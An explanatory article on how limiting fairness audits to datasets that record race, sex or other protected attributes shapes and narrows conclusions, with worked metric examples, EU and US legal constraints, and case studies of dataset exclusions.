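# How the choice of datasets with recorded race, sex or nationality shapes the results of fairness audits

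## Fairness audits, protected attributes and external validity

A fairness audit compares how a predictive model treats different groups of people, such as loan applicants, defendants or patients of different races. The groups are defined by a protected attribute, a personal characteristic such as race, sex or nationality on which law or human rights instruments forbid discrimination (many papers call it a "sensitive attribute"). The auditor has to know which group each person belongs to, and many datasets lack that information. Researchers therefore usually apply an attribute filter, which means they include a dataset only if it has at least one recorded attribute, a protected attribute stored for each person rather than guessed afterwards. For example, *TabTune* (2025), a paper on a software library for tabular models, limits its fairness tests to datasets with explicitly identified sensitive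 features.

Using only datasets that record race, sex or nationality is easy to justify in a single study, since researchers can't directly measure a gap between groups they can't identify. The effect on a whole field's conclusions is harder to judge. These datasets may differ from those without such records, and researchers who report that a method works for credit scoring normally mean credit scoring in general, not just cases where the applicants' sex was recorded.

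Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, says the typical audit compares several mitigation methods, reports accuracy alongside the gaps between groups, and recommends one method under a rule fixed in advance. A mitigation method changes the data, the training or the predictions to reduce those gaps. Agencies that buy risk-scoring tools and firms that file under anti-discrimination rules produce such audits. Some mitigation methods use protected attributes to fit or adjust the model, and the evaluation uses them again. Without these attributes, the auditor cannot tell whom a change helped or harmed, or whether the gap changed.

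### Measuring a gap between groups

Suppose a bank's model handles 100 applications from group A and 100 from group B. It approves 60 people in group A and 45 in group B. The approval rates are 0.60 and 0.45, so the demographic parity difference is 0.15. With more than two groups, the measure is the highest rate minus the lowest:

$$\max_g \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=g) \;-\; \min_g \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid S=g)$$

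Here $\hat{Y}=1$ means a positive prediction (an approval) and $S$ is the group. The calculation uses only the decision and the group, not whether the approved people go on to repay.

Now suppose the bank also knows who would have repaid. (In practice it learns this only about the people it lends to, but the example is simpler if it knows for all 200.)

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
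| Approved, out of everyone | 60 of 100 (0.60) | 45 of 100 (0.45) | 0.15 |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 48 of 60 (0.80) | 38 of 50 (0.76) | 0.04 |
| Approved, out of those who would default | 12 of 40 (0.30) | 7 of 50 (0.14) | 0.16 |

The second row gives the true positive rate in each group and the third row the false positive rate. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a standard called equalized odds, which a model meets when both rates are the same in every group. A perfect model would approve exactly the 60 people in group A and the 50 in group B who would repay. Both gaps in error rates would be zero, but the demographic parity difference would still be 0.10. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) motivates equalized odds by noting that requiring equal approval rates rules out even a perfect model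 when groups differ in their true outcomes. To test for equalized odds, an auditor also needs a trustworthy outcome for each person, in addition to a recorded attribute.

Equalized odds yields two gaps, one in true positive rates and one in false positive rates, and papers and toolkits reduce them to one number in different ways. Fairlearn, an open-source library for fairness measurement, takes the larger gap, and so does Tomar. That gives 0.16 for the bank. *Bias Begins with Data* (Simson, Fabris and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "equalized odds difference" for the true positive gap alone, which is 0.04. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) adds the two gaps and gets 0.20, on a scale that runs up to 2. The toolkit AIF360 averages them with their signs, which gives −0.10 if group B is the disadvantaged one. With signed averaging,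 opposite gaps can cancel. If group B's true positive rate is 0.10 higher than group A's and its false positive rate is 0.10 lower, the average is zero although neither rate matches.

So the same bank looks almost fair in one paper and clearly unfair in another, even with the same dataset. The version that uses only true positives corresponds to a relaxed standard that Hardt and colleagues proposed, and *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* recommends it for cases where wrongful refusals are a bigger worry than wrongful approvals. But two papers that both report an "equalized odds difference" may not be comparable, so a reader has to check the formula first.

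### Benchmark comparisons and system audits

Two kinds of study report these measures, and the attribute filter matters differently in each.

A benchmark comparison runs several models or mitigation methods on a set of public datasets to see which does best. Simson and colleagues ran seven mitigation methods and a plain baseline on 136 scenarios, each pairing one dataset with one choice of protected attribute or attributes. They repeated each run five times, which produced 5,440 trained models. Many comparisons are far smaller, such as the one in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), which uses six scenarios from three datasets.

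A system audit examines one system that an organisation has deployed or plans to deploy, on the people it scores. A bank that checks its own default-prediction tool is doing a system audit, and *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) uses credit card data from Taiwan to represent that case. If the bank's records lack race or sex, it can collect the information, estimate it or give up, but it cannot switch to other customers whose records include it. Researchers who run benchmark comparisons can choose among datasets, but only those that record the protected attributes they want to study.

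*Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (Fabris, Messina and colleagues, 2022) found that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were the most used datasets in the field, despite their well-documented flaws. Adult holds answers to a March 1994 US Census Bureau survey and is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. COMPAS covers defendants in Broward County, Florida, whom a risk-assessment tool of the same name scored in 2013 and 2014, and is used to predict whether they reoffend within two years. German Credit describes 1,000 people who borrowed from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975 and is used to predict whether they repaid on time.

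The news organisation ProPublica compiled the COMPAS records for a system audit, to test the tool for racial bias, and researchers later used the same file as a benchmark for mitigation methods. The records are direct evidence for questions about the tool in Broward County. In a comparison of mitigation methods, they are one example from many prediction tasks, and the comparison is of little use outside the county unless the other tasks resemble this one.

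### Internal validity, external validity and the target population

Social scientists discuss this problem in terms of internal and external validity. Campbell drew the distinction in 1957, as Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) recount in *Statistical Conclusion Validity and Internal Validity*. Internal validity concerns whether a treatment made a difference in the case studied, and external validity concerns which other populations, settings and variables the effect also holds for. EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About External Validity* uses the familiar example of whether results from laboratory experiments on college students apply to the general public.

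In a benchmark comparison, the treatment is the mitigation method. The comparison is internally valid if the method itself narrowed the gap on the tested datasets, rather than a lucky random seed or a different way of cleaning the data. It is externally valid if the method would also narrow the gap on untested datasets. *Principles from Clinical Research for NLP Model Generalization* (2023) argues that internal validity must be established first, because an effect that is not real in the study cannot generalise.

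Usage in machine learning is a little looser. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) puts false labels and too few test examples under internal validity, so it treats internal validity as a matter of reliable measurement more than of cause and effect. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, also treat construct validity as a separate type, which concerns whether the measured quantity reflects what the research question is about. Choosing between a gap of 0.04 and a gap of 0.16 for the same bank is a problem of construct validity, and adding more datasets will not solve it.

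Shadish and colleagues insist that validity is a property of inferences, not of designs or methods. It is not a property of datasets either, which is useful to remember when people argue about Adult or COMPAS. Adult can support a narrow conclusion about American incomes in 1994 without supporting a broad one about automated decisions.

How broad a study's conclusion may be depends on its target population of datasets, meaning all the prediction tasks to which the researchers intend the conclusion to apply. This population might be every credit-scoring task in Europe, or every tabular dataset about people. Ideally, as *Methodology of Algorithm Engineering* (2023) points out, a study's datasets would be a random sample from the target population, because statistical generalisation is then straightforward. Benchmark comparisons rarely use anything close to a random sample. *Over-optimism in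 benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (2021) finds that many benchmark studies do not clearly report their criteria for including datasets, and recommends that researchers fix these criteria before they start.

A fairness audit involves two samples, one of people and one of datasets, which are easy to confuse. Adult has 48,842 rows, enough for a precise estimate of the gap between men and women in Adult, but it is only one dataset. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, call the step from the sampled rows to new rows of the same kind a generalisation inference, and the step from one benchmark to other relevant benchmarks an extrapolation inference. Extrapolation needs evidence that performance stays similar across related tasks and data sources, and more rows from the same source do not supply it. According to *A Plea for Neutral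 Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012), comparison studies usually include no more than 10 to 15 datasets, which is probably too few given how much performance varies between datasets.

A large number of tasks can hide how few datasets record protected attributes. The main evaluation in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) covers 120 tasks, all derived from a single US census source. The paper adds 12 tasks from other well-known fairness datasets to test whether its results extend beyond that source. This is a proper check of external validity across sources, but the added datasets also record gender, race or age, so it cannot show whether the results hold for datasets without such attributes.

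Some conclusions generalize better than others. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss a well-known case in image recognition, in which researchers built a new test set for the ImageNet benchmark by following the original procedure. Models scored about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. If fairness results followed this pattern, the size of a gap measured on Adult would mean little for other datasets, but a ranking of mitigation methods might still hold. However, the ImageNet evidence is about accuracy, and a gap between groups depends on how those groups differ in a particular dataset, so the parallel has yet to be tested.

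### Dropping datasets and dropping rows

Attributes can be missing for a whole dataset or for some of the people in it, and the remedies are not the same.

When some rows lack an attribute, the software of Simson and colleagues lets researchers delete those rows, delete the column, or fill in the missing values. Each option can distort the result, particularly if one group withholds the information more often than another. But the dataset stays in the study, and the rows with known attributes give some idea of what the incomplete rows look like.

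When a dataset doesn't record the protected attribute, it is left out of the study. Simson and colleagues excluded data on doses of the blood thinner warfarin for this reason, along with polling data from the 2016 US presidential election. The warfarin patients still have a sex and an ethnicity, and a dosing model may well serve some of them worse than others, even if no one can measure the difference from the file.

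Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, gives arithmetic for this situation. Li studied benchmarks for tasks such as search and recommendation, not fairness, but the formula holds for any average over units, and the units can be datasets. Let $W$ be the share of the target population that a rule excludes. Let $\Delta_O$ be the average difference between two methods on the kept units, and $\Delta_U$ the same difference on the excluded ones. Then

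$$\Delta_{\text{target}} = (1-W)\,\Delta_O + W\,\Delta_U .$$

In a hypothetical audit, the attribute filter removes 60 percent of the relevant datasets, and method M narrows the gap by 0.02 more than method N on the rest. M's average lead across all the relevant datasets disappears if N narrows the gap by just over 0.013 more than M on the excluded ones. When a filter removes most of the datasets, a smaller opposite difference on the excluded ones can therefore cancel the lead. Li notes that reweighting the remaining datasets does not help, because a fixed rule gives the excluded ones no chance of selection.

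The next step is to measure $\Delta_U$. Li did something close to this for one benchmark, built from the dictionary database WordNet, by recovering the entries that the benchmark had left out as possible answers. One of 15 comparisons between models changed direction, and only under one of two metrics. In fairness research, datasets are excluded because nobody recorded the groups, and the same missing records are an obstacle to measuring $\Delta_U$.

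### Auditability against coverage

Using only datasets that record protected attributes ensures auditability, meaning that an auditor can measure differences between groups. But it may greatly reduce coverage, the share of the relevant tasks, places and populations that the chosen datasets represent. For example, nearly 60 percent of the 44 datasets that Simson and colleagues assembled come from the United States. Researchers hold roughly four views on how to handle this tradeoff.

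One option is to audit only datasets with recorded protected attributes and accept narrower conclusions, on the grounds that measuring gaps on a few datasets is more useful than guessing them on many. Simson and colleagues followed this reasoning when they excluded a dataset of football players whose nationality an earlier study had predicted from their names. They thought the predictions would add needless uncertainty.

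The same researchers are also the clearest example of a second view, which is to keep using only datasets that record protected attributes, but to use more of them. The benefit depends on how much conclusions change from one dataset to another, and if they hardly change, three datasets were already enough.

Others would keep datasets without recorded attributes and get information about the groups in other ways, such as by guessing the attribute from a proxy like a surname or address. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* takes this approach. The case for it is strongest if datasets without recorded attributes differ systematically from those with them, because adding more datasets with recorded attributes would then not correct the bias. The case is weakest where the guesses are wrong more often for one group than for another.

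The fourth view is to judge each system in its own setting and to expect little from general rankings. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* concedes that comparison studies ignore the substantive context of their datasets. A method that scores well across many datasets may do poorly on a specific one. On this view, a bank that wants to know whether its model is fair to its applicants would do better to find out who they are than to rely on general rankings.

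## Why many datasets record no protected attributes

A bank that wants to check its model for unfairness may not know its applicants' race or sex, because the law forbids it to ask or because applicants decline to answer. A bank that does have this information may delete it before sharing the data. Many organisations never ask because they see no use for the answers. These causes affect some attributes, countries and industries far more than others, so the datasets that do record protected attributes are not typical of datasets in general.

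### European data protection law

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, sets a stricter rule for special categories of personal data. These cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, as well as genetic data and biometric data used to identify a person. Organisations may not process such data unless one of ten exceptions applies, such as explicit consent, scientific research under a law that provides safeguards, or a substantial public interest with a basis in law.

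A European lender can store sex, age and nationality under the GDPR's ordinary rules, but it needs an exception to store special categories of data such as ethnicity and religion. European company data therefore probably contains sex and age much more often than ethnicity or religion.

Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring) to process special categories of data where this was strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This exception did not cover deployers, the organisations that use a system, so a bank that bought its scoring tool from a vendor could not rely on it. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the exception in light of the conflict between preventing discrimination and protecting personal data.

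On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening the exception as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on the AI part on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Legal basis for processing special categories of personal data for bias detection*. The resulting law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), deletes Article 10(5) and puts a broader exception in a new Article 4a. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 10 was not due to apply until 2 August, so the original exception never took effect.

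Article 4a keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers of those systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The recitals mention tools that score applications for public permits, where bias could keep some groups from public services. The extension creates no duty to look for bias. In January 2026, the National Law Review reported, the EU's data protection authorities had recommended allowing such processing only where strictly necessary, and the final text applies that limit to everyone who uses the permission.

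An organisation that relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions. It must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work, and record why. It must pseudonymise the data, restrict their re-use, and control and document who has access. It may not pass the data to other parties, and it must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

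The bans on sharing and keeping the data matter most for fairness research. A bank in Lyon can now test its model for ethnic bias under Article 4a, but it cannot send the same data to a university or put it in a public repository. The reform should make more system audits possible, but it adds nothing to the public datasets researchers use for benchmark comparisons.

The Digital Omnibus would also amend the GDPR itself, but those amendments are not law, so Article 9 is unchanged for now. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October 2026 that the member states had agreed their negotiating position (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they still have to negotiate with Parliament and that their position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data.

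### Lending rules in the United States

In American lending, whether a creditor may ask about protected attributes depends on the type of loan. Regulation B, which the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau is responsible for, implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under its *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor generally "shall not inquire" about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex. Without this information, a lender has a harder time discriminating on purpose or noticing that it discriminates by accident.

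The main exception to the ban is a self-test, in which a lender collects the information to check its own compliance and tells applicants that answering is optional. The ban does not cover age, and lenders may ask about immigration status but not national origin.

Mortgages are an exception. The CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes* requires a lender to ask for ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age when someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home. The lender must explain that the federal government wants the information to monitor discrimination. A separate rule, Regulation C, requires many lenders to report race, ethnicity and sex under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act.

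| Type of credit | Race and ethnicity | Sex | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loan or credit card | May not ask, except in a self-test | May not ask, except in a self-test or through an optional title such as Ms. or Mr. | May not ask, except in a self-test |
| Mortgage on a main home | Must ask | Must ask | May not ask, except in a self-test |
| Small business loan from a covered lender | Must ask about the main owners, with compliance due from 2028 | Must ask about the main owners, with compliance due from 2028 | May not ask, except in a self-test |

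Someone who applies to one bank for a mortgage and a car loan will be asked about race on the mortgage form but not on the car loan form. An auditor can therefore compare the bank's mortgage decisions by race directly, but for the car loans would need a self-test or a guess at each applicant's race.

Even for home loans, the records are incomplete. Regulation B's requirement to collect protected attributes excludes vacation homes, rental units and most home equity lines of credit. The mortgage disclosure data also omit small lenders, because the CFPB exempted institutions with assets of $59 million or less from collecting data in 2026.

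The CFPB changed Regulation B twice in 2026 (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). A rule of 22 April removed the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that disproportionately harmed one group, even without intent to discriminate. Fair housing groups sued in May (Casey, 2026, *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections*), and the rule took effect on 21 July. Written arguments are expected to run until 12 January 2027, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor.

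The CFPB's summary lists no change to the ban on asking about protected attributes or to the duty to record them for mortgages. The April rule could still lead to fewer records, because lenders that no longer face liability for unintended effects under this law have less reason to run self-tests.

The second rule, of 1 May, concerns small business loans. In 2023 the CFPB had told lenders to collect detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity, along with prices and reasons for refusal. The new rule drops all of these. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB final rule narrows small business lending data collection requirements* gives 1 January 2028 as the compliance date. Auditors will be able to compare approval rates between broad groups, but the required data will not show whether one group pays more for its loans, or whether a gap affects only some people in a broad category such as "Asian".

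### Refusals and deletions

Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their ethnicity, race and sex, but applicants may leave the questions blank. If they do and the lender can see them, in person or by video, the lender must note these details from appearance or surname as far as possible. The CFPB gives lenders the same instruction for mortgage disclosure data. A lender that receives a blank form by post does not have to ask again, and the CFPB treats online forms without video the same way.

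A mortgage file can contain applicants' own answers, loan officers' impressions and blanks, all in the same column. A recorded attribute may therefore be a guess, since a loan officer who infers an applicant's race from a surname is guessing just as a researcher would be who did so later. Online applications probably produce more blanks than applications made at a branch. If too many applicants leave the column empty, the dataset is no more useful for an audit than one from a lender that never asked.

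Other organisations have the attribute but remove it before release, because removing names is often not enough to protect people's privacy. In a loan file from a small town, the combination of age, occupation and ethnicity may fit only one resident, and anyone who recognises that person can see their debts. The publisher can drop the ethnicity column, merge small groups into "other", or release synthetic records that imitate the real ones. Dropping the column is the simplest option, but the released dataset then fails the attribute filter. Outside researchers can't run the audit without the original file, which only the organisation has.

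### Collectors with no use for the information

Most datasets are by-products of other work, and their columns reflect that work. Bank Marketing, a popular dataset in fairness research, is a Portuguese bank's record of phone calls that tried to sell term deposits. The bank noted clients' age, job and marital status, which could help predict who would buy. *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) compared nine articles that used the data and found that they differed in which of these details they treated as the protected attribute. Bank Marketing can be used in fairness audits because some details useful for selling happen to be covered by anti-discrimination law, but it has no column for race or sex.

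Researchers sometimes extract a protected attribute from a dataset that does not record it. Simson, Fabris and Kern found that 10 of 22 publications using German Credit reported extracting borrowers' sex from one of its columns. The three researchers point out that the column does not hold that information. German Credit, one of the three most used fairness datasets, should therefore be excluded from audits by sex.

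### Which attributes fairness datasets contain

*Lazy Data Practices* counts what the datasets used in fairness research record. It starts from an earlier survey of fairness datasets by Fabris and colleagues and covers articles from fairness and machine learning conferences between 2014 and June 2021. The researchers selected 142 articles that used tabular data for fair classification. These articles drew on 36 datasets, and the researchers annotated 280 uses, counting each dataset in each article as one use.

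They then compiled a list of protected attributes from six human rights texts (from the United Nations, Africa, the Arab states, Southeast Asia, the Americas and the EU), US fair-lending law and EU fair-hiring law. They included an attribute if one of these texts explicitly names it as a forbidden ground for discrimination. The list has seven categories, from gender and sexual identity to age.

Race appears in all eight sources, as does religion, belief or creed. Race is among the most used attributes in fairness research, but none of the 36 datasets records religion, belief or opinion. Three datasets have information on disability or health, which no experiment in the survey used as a protected attribute. Socioeconomic attributes are more common in the data, but researchers seldom treat them as protected.

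Simson, Fabris and Kern argue that data protection law only partly explains why many datasets omit protected attributes. Article 9 of the GDPR restricts data on both race and religion, yet datasets record race more often, which supports their argument. American record-keeping probably explains more of this difference. US mortgage disclosure rules require race but not religion, and census data often lack religion too. Race is a poor substitute for religion because US statistics have long classed Middle Eastern and North African people as white, so an audit by race can entirely miss discrimination against Muslims of Arab descent.

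American law limits what employers may ask about disability. The researchers also suspect that the variety of conditions discourages people from recording it, since a single yes-or-no column would group people with very different needs. Even in a narrow field such as speech recognition for people with speech disorders, data are scarce.

Wealth is different because datasets often record it. Household surveys measure poverty only coarsely, and in poorer countries sometimes not at all, but the greater obstacle may be that researchers often treat wealth as a model's input or the outcome to predict, rather than as a protected attribute. In Adult, for example, models predict income, so most researchers do not ask whether a model is unfair to the poor. The paper adds that people tend to see wealth as a matter of merit, which makes protecting it seem less natural.

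Since the corpus ends in 2021, the researchers also checked papers from two 2023 conferences, including any type of data. Eight of the ten most popular datasets were the same. They found isolated experiments on disability, property and sexual orientation, and still none on religion. The main change was the use of Folktables, a newer collection of data from US census surveys. Adult's share of dataset uses fell from 30 to 20 percent, but Adult and Folktables together accounted for 23 of 64 uses, or 36 percent. The field may have depended slightly more on American census data than before, though the two sets of papers are not strictly comparable.

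*Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 164 publications on fairness in software engineering and found that most used structured datasets such as Adult and examined one attribute at a time.

The 2024 count covers 36 datasets that fairness researchers had already chosen, so nearly all of them had been screened in some way for protected attributes. The count shows which attributes are available within that group. It cannot show what share of all datasets lack every protected attribute, or whether there is a good dataset with religion that no one in the survey used.

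### How law, sector and country select the datasets

Whether a dataset records protected attributes depends on where it comes from, which industry produced it and what the collector wanted it for. Datasets that record them are therefore not a random sample of prediction tasks.

Three financial datasets appear more than once in the 2023 papers, and none is American: German Credit, Bank Marketing from Portugal, and credit card data from Taiwan. This is the pattern one would expect if Regulation B keeps American lenders from asking most borrowers about race or sex. The regulation is probably not the only reason, since banks everywhere are reluctant to publish customer files. The popular American datasets come from courts and census surveys, where public bodies record race.

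Using only datasets that record a protected attribute distorts a sample more when some kinds of dataset record it much more often than others. Suppose a researcher wants to draw conclusions about 100 American loan datasets, of which 20 concern mortgages and 80 concern car loans and credit cards. Race is recorded in 18 of the mortgage datasets but only 2 of the others. If the researcher uses only the datasets that record race, mortgages make up 90 percent of the sample but 20 percent of the target population. If the researcher finds twice as many datasets by the same rule, mortgages will still make up 90 percent of the sample.

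If the researcher weighted the two consumer datasets to represent all 80, the results might be skewed, because these two would probably come from lenders that chose to run a self-test, and such lenders may well be more careful than the rest. Reweighting is impossible for religion, because none of the 36 datasets in the 2024 study record it.

A lopsided sample can still give the right answer if a mitigation method works as well on car loans as on mortgages. It may not, because mortgage lenders know that regulators can compare their decisions by race and may already have dealt with the worst gaps. Car lenders don't record race, so larger gaps could persist there without anyone noticing.

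## The case for auditing only datasets with recorded attributes

Supporters of auditing only datasets with recorded attributes argue that a study loses nothing it could have measured by excluding the rest. Car loan files without borrowers' race, for example, may hide large gaps, but supporters say these files can't reveal them. They add that excluding such files avoids publishing figures that depend on guesses about borrowers' race.

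### Why the gap can't be calculated

Suppose a lender receives 100 applications and approves 40. The lender knows from an anonymous survey that 30 applicants belong to group A, but not which 30. The table gives three possibilities. The gap is group A's approval rate minus everyone else's.

| Approved from group A | Group A's rate | Everyone else's rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 30 | 0.00 | 0.57 (40 of 70) | −0.57 |
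| 12 of 30 | 0.40 | 0.40 (28 of 70) | 0.00 |
| 30 of 30 | 1.00 | 0.14 (10 of 70) | +0.86 |

If $k$ is the number of people approved from group A, then

$$\text{gap} = \frac{k}{30} - \frac{40-k}{70}.$$

The lender's records fit every whole-number value of $k$ from 0 to 30 equally well, so group A's approval rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The records are compatible with severe discrimination against group A, severe discrimination in its favour, and exact parity.

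Even with 100,000 applications in the same proportions, the gap could still lie anywhere between −0.57 and +0.86. The range shrinks when nearly everyone gets the same decision, but most decisions worth auditing are more evenly split. If the lender had approved 99 of the original 100 applications, the gap could only lie between about −0.03 and +0.01, and the lender could rule out a large difference in approval rates without knowing anyone's group.

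Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove a general version of this result. They consider an auditor who has one dataset with decisions and proxies, such as addresses, and another, such as a census, with the same proxies and people's groups. Unless the proxies predict either the group or the decision perfectly, more than one value of the gap in approval rates fits both datasets, however large they are. The same is true of gaps in true positive rates, so knowing who repaid doesn't solve the problem. An auditor can get a single answer by assuming that people with the same proxies have the same chance of approval whatever their group. But that assumption rules out any discrimination between neighbours, which the audit is partly meant to detect.

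Proxies do narrow the range. To see by how much, Kallus and colleagues took US mortgage applications with self-reported race, set the race column aside, and tried to recover the gaps in approval rates from applicants' county and income. The resulting ranges contained the true gaps, but they were wide and also contained zero. An auditor with only this information could not have said whether there was any racial gap. (The public file has no surnames, which might have narrowed the ranges further.)

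In their other test, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, the proxies were patients' genes, which predict race much better than a county does. This time the range was narrow enough to show that a dosing algorithm correctly recommended a high dose less often for Asian patients than for others. The claim that nothing can be measured without the attribute is therefore a little too strong, since a very good proxy may be enough to establish the direction of a gap, though not its exact size. But ordinary business files rarely contain a proxy as informative as a genotype.

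### A common reference for comparing methods

A benchmark comparison needs to test every mitigation method in the same way. If two teams use the sex column in Adult, they agree on who is a man and who is a woman, so any difference between their results must come from something else. If each team instead guesses who belongs to which group, some of the difference may come from the guesses.

Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness Under Unawareness*, studied a common method of guessing race that assigns a person to a group only if the estimated probability exceeds a cut-off. On mortgage data, the error in the estimated gap between groups depended strongly on the cut-off. Two teams using the same lender's data and the same proxy could therefore report different gaps if they chose different cut-offs.

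An auditor can't reliably deal with this by choosing the most accurate guesser. In *Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information*, Awasthi, Beutel and colleagues (2021) compared several guessers on Adult and found that their accuracy was a poor guide to how well they estimated the gap. They also prove that the most accurate possible guesser can produce the maximum gap of 1 in true positive rates for a model whose real gap is zero. This can happen when the guesser relies on the same piece of information as the model. Among people with a good outcome, the guesser then puts everyone the model approves in one group and everyone it rejects in the other.

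All three research teams tested their methods on datasets that record the attribute. They hid it, then guessed it or calculated a range, and compared the result with the recorded data. This is perhaps the best argument for the filter, because it should also persuade people who dislike it. Anyone who wants to keep datasets without recorded attributes still needs some datasets with them, to find out how far to trust the substitute.

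The argument is weaker if the record is unreliable, as with loan officers' impressions of race or German Credit's supposed sex column. The New York police data on street stops, which many researchers treat as recording race, has a column for the suspect's race "description", which suggests that it contains officers' impressions. A study that uses only recorded attributes may therefore still rely on other people's guesses, even though it adds none of its own.

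### Contested guesses and undisclosed attributes

Guessed attributes are also easier to challenge when money is at stake. The CFPB used race estimates from surnames and addresses in a case against Ally Bank over car loans, which ended in a $98 million settlement. Chen and colleagues recount that the case was controversial, partly because studies had found that the estimates tended to overstate racial gaps. There would have been less to dispute if the borrowers' race had been recorded.

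American car lenders generally may not ask about race, so the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) had no record of borrowers' race to use. If it had required one, it could not have analysed the loans by race. Requiring recorded attributes is much easier to defend in a benchmark comparison than in an audit of a particular lender.

The filter also has an ethical justification. According to Kallus and colleagues, health insurers don't know the race of most of their members, partly because people fear discrimination if they reveal it. An auditor who guesses a member's race from a surname overrides that person's choice and creates a label that someone could later misuse. Researchers can avoid creating such a label by leaving the dataset out.

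This reason applies best to people who were asked and declined. A car buyer whom the lender was not allowed to ask hasn't refused, and might welcome an audit. It is also a stronger objection to guessing each person's group than to calculating a range, which needs only the make-up of each area and labels no one.

### From 376 competitions to two

Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, give figures for how the filter works in practice. They wanted to test models written by practitioners, so they went to Kaggle, a website where organisations post data and the public competes to make predictions from it. Kaggle listed 376 competitions at the time.

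The two researchers checked each competition's data for 12 protected attributes. They took the list from Chen and colleagues, who had compiled it from US housing and credit law. It includes race, sex, religion, disability and receiving public assistance. Only seven competitions had data on any of the 12.

Biswas and Rajan then dropped competitions in which the prediction could not be good or bad for anyone. One of these came from the bank Santander and recorded customers' age and sex. The task was to recommend a suitable product to each customer, and the researchers saw no way to call a recommendation fair or unfair. (One could disagree. A bank that steers women away from investment products may well be treating them unfairly.)

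Two competitions were left. One was from Home Credit, which lends to people who can't get loans from traditional banks, and involved predicting who would repay. The other involved predicting which passengers survived the sinking of the Titanic. The researchers added three datasets from earlier fairness studies (Adult, German Credit and Bank Marketing) and tested eight highly rated models on each of the five.

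Seven of 376 is less than 2 percent, but that can't be read as the share of datasets about people that record protected attributes. Many Kaggle competitions have nothing to do with people, including a well-known one on the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle. To judge how much the filter removes, one would need to know how many of the 376 involved predictions about individuals, which the study doesn't report.

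The two remaining datasets both pass because they have a column for sex and an outcome that is clearly good or bad for the person, but they differ greatly in value. Home Credit has data on more than 300,000 loan applications, and lenders make such decisions every day. The Titanic data has 891 passengers and doesn't correspond to a decision that anyone uses a model to make.

### What FairGround leaves out

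FairGround, the collection of 44 datasets that Simson and colleagues assembled, comes with a list of exclusions. The team started from 37 datasets in the earlier survey by Fabris and colleagues and added Folktables, the newer US census data. They dropped 11 datasets that were not public or had restricted access. They dropped another 18 because they could not recreate the data or because the data did not fit a standard fairness task, which needs input columns, an outcome to predict and a protected attribute. (These numbers don't subtract neatly to 44, because the team counted different versions of a dataset separately.)

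The group of 18 breaks down as follows.

| Excluded data | Datasets | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Polls from the 2016 US presidential election | 2 | Individual people |
| Cancer cases and deaths | 3 | Individual people, since the main dataset has only state totals |
| US credit scores | 2 | Individual people, since the main dataset has only totals by score and racial group |
| Warfarin dosing | 4 | Patients' demographics |
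| Football players | 1 | A clear protected attribute and outcome, according to the team |
| Diabetes in Pima women | 1 | A clear protected attribute, according to the team |
| Extra versions of COMPAS | 4 | A clear account of how they differ from the original |
| 1990 US census extract | 1 | A clear prediction task |

The exclusions have very different consequences. Each row of the election data is a poll, with its dates, sample size and polling company. The data contains no individuals, so a fairness study can leave it out without missing any gap between groups.

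The credit data comes from a 2007 Federal Reserve report to Congress, which used the scores of 301,536 people. The published version gives only totals for each score and racial group. These totals are enough to calculate what share of each group would qualify at a given cut-off, and so to measure a gap in approvals, but researchers can't use them to train a new model on individual borrowers. In this case, the rule excludes data that is usable for an audit, though not for a benchmark comparison.

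FairGround is not entirely consistent about this. It includes Communities and Crime, which doesn't record individuals' race either. Each row in that dataset is an American community, and the protected attribute is a figure such as the percentage of Asian residents.

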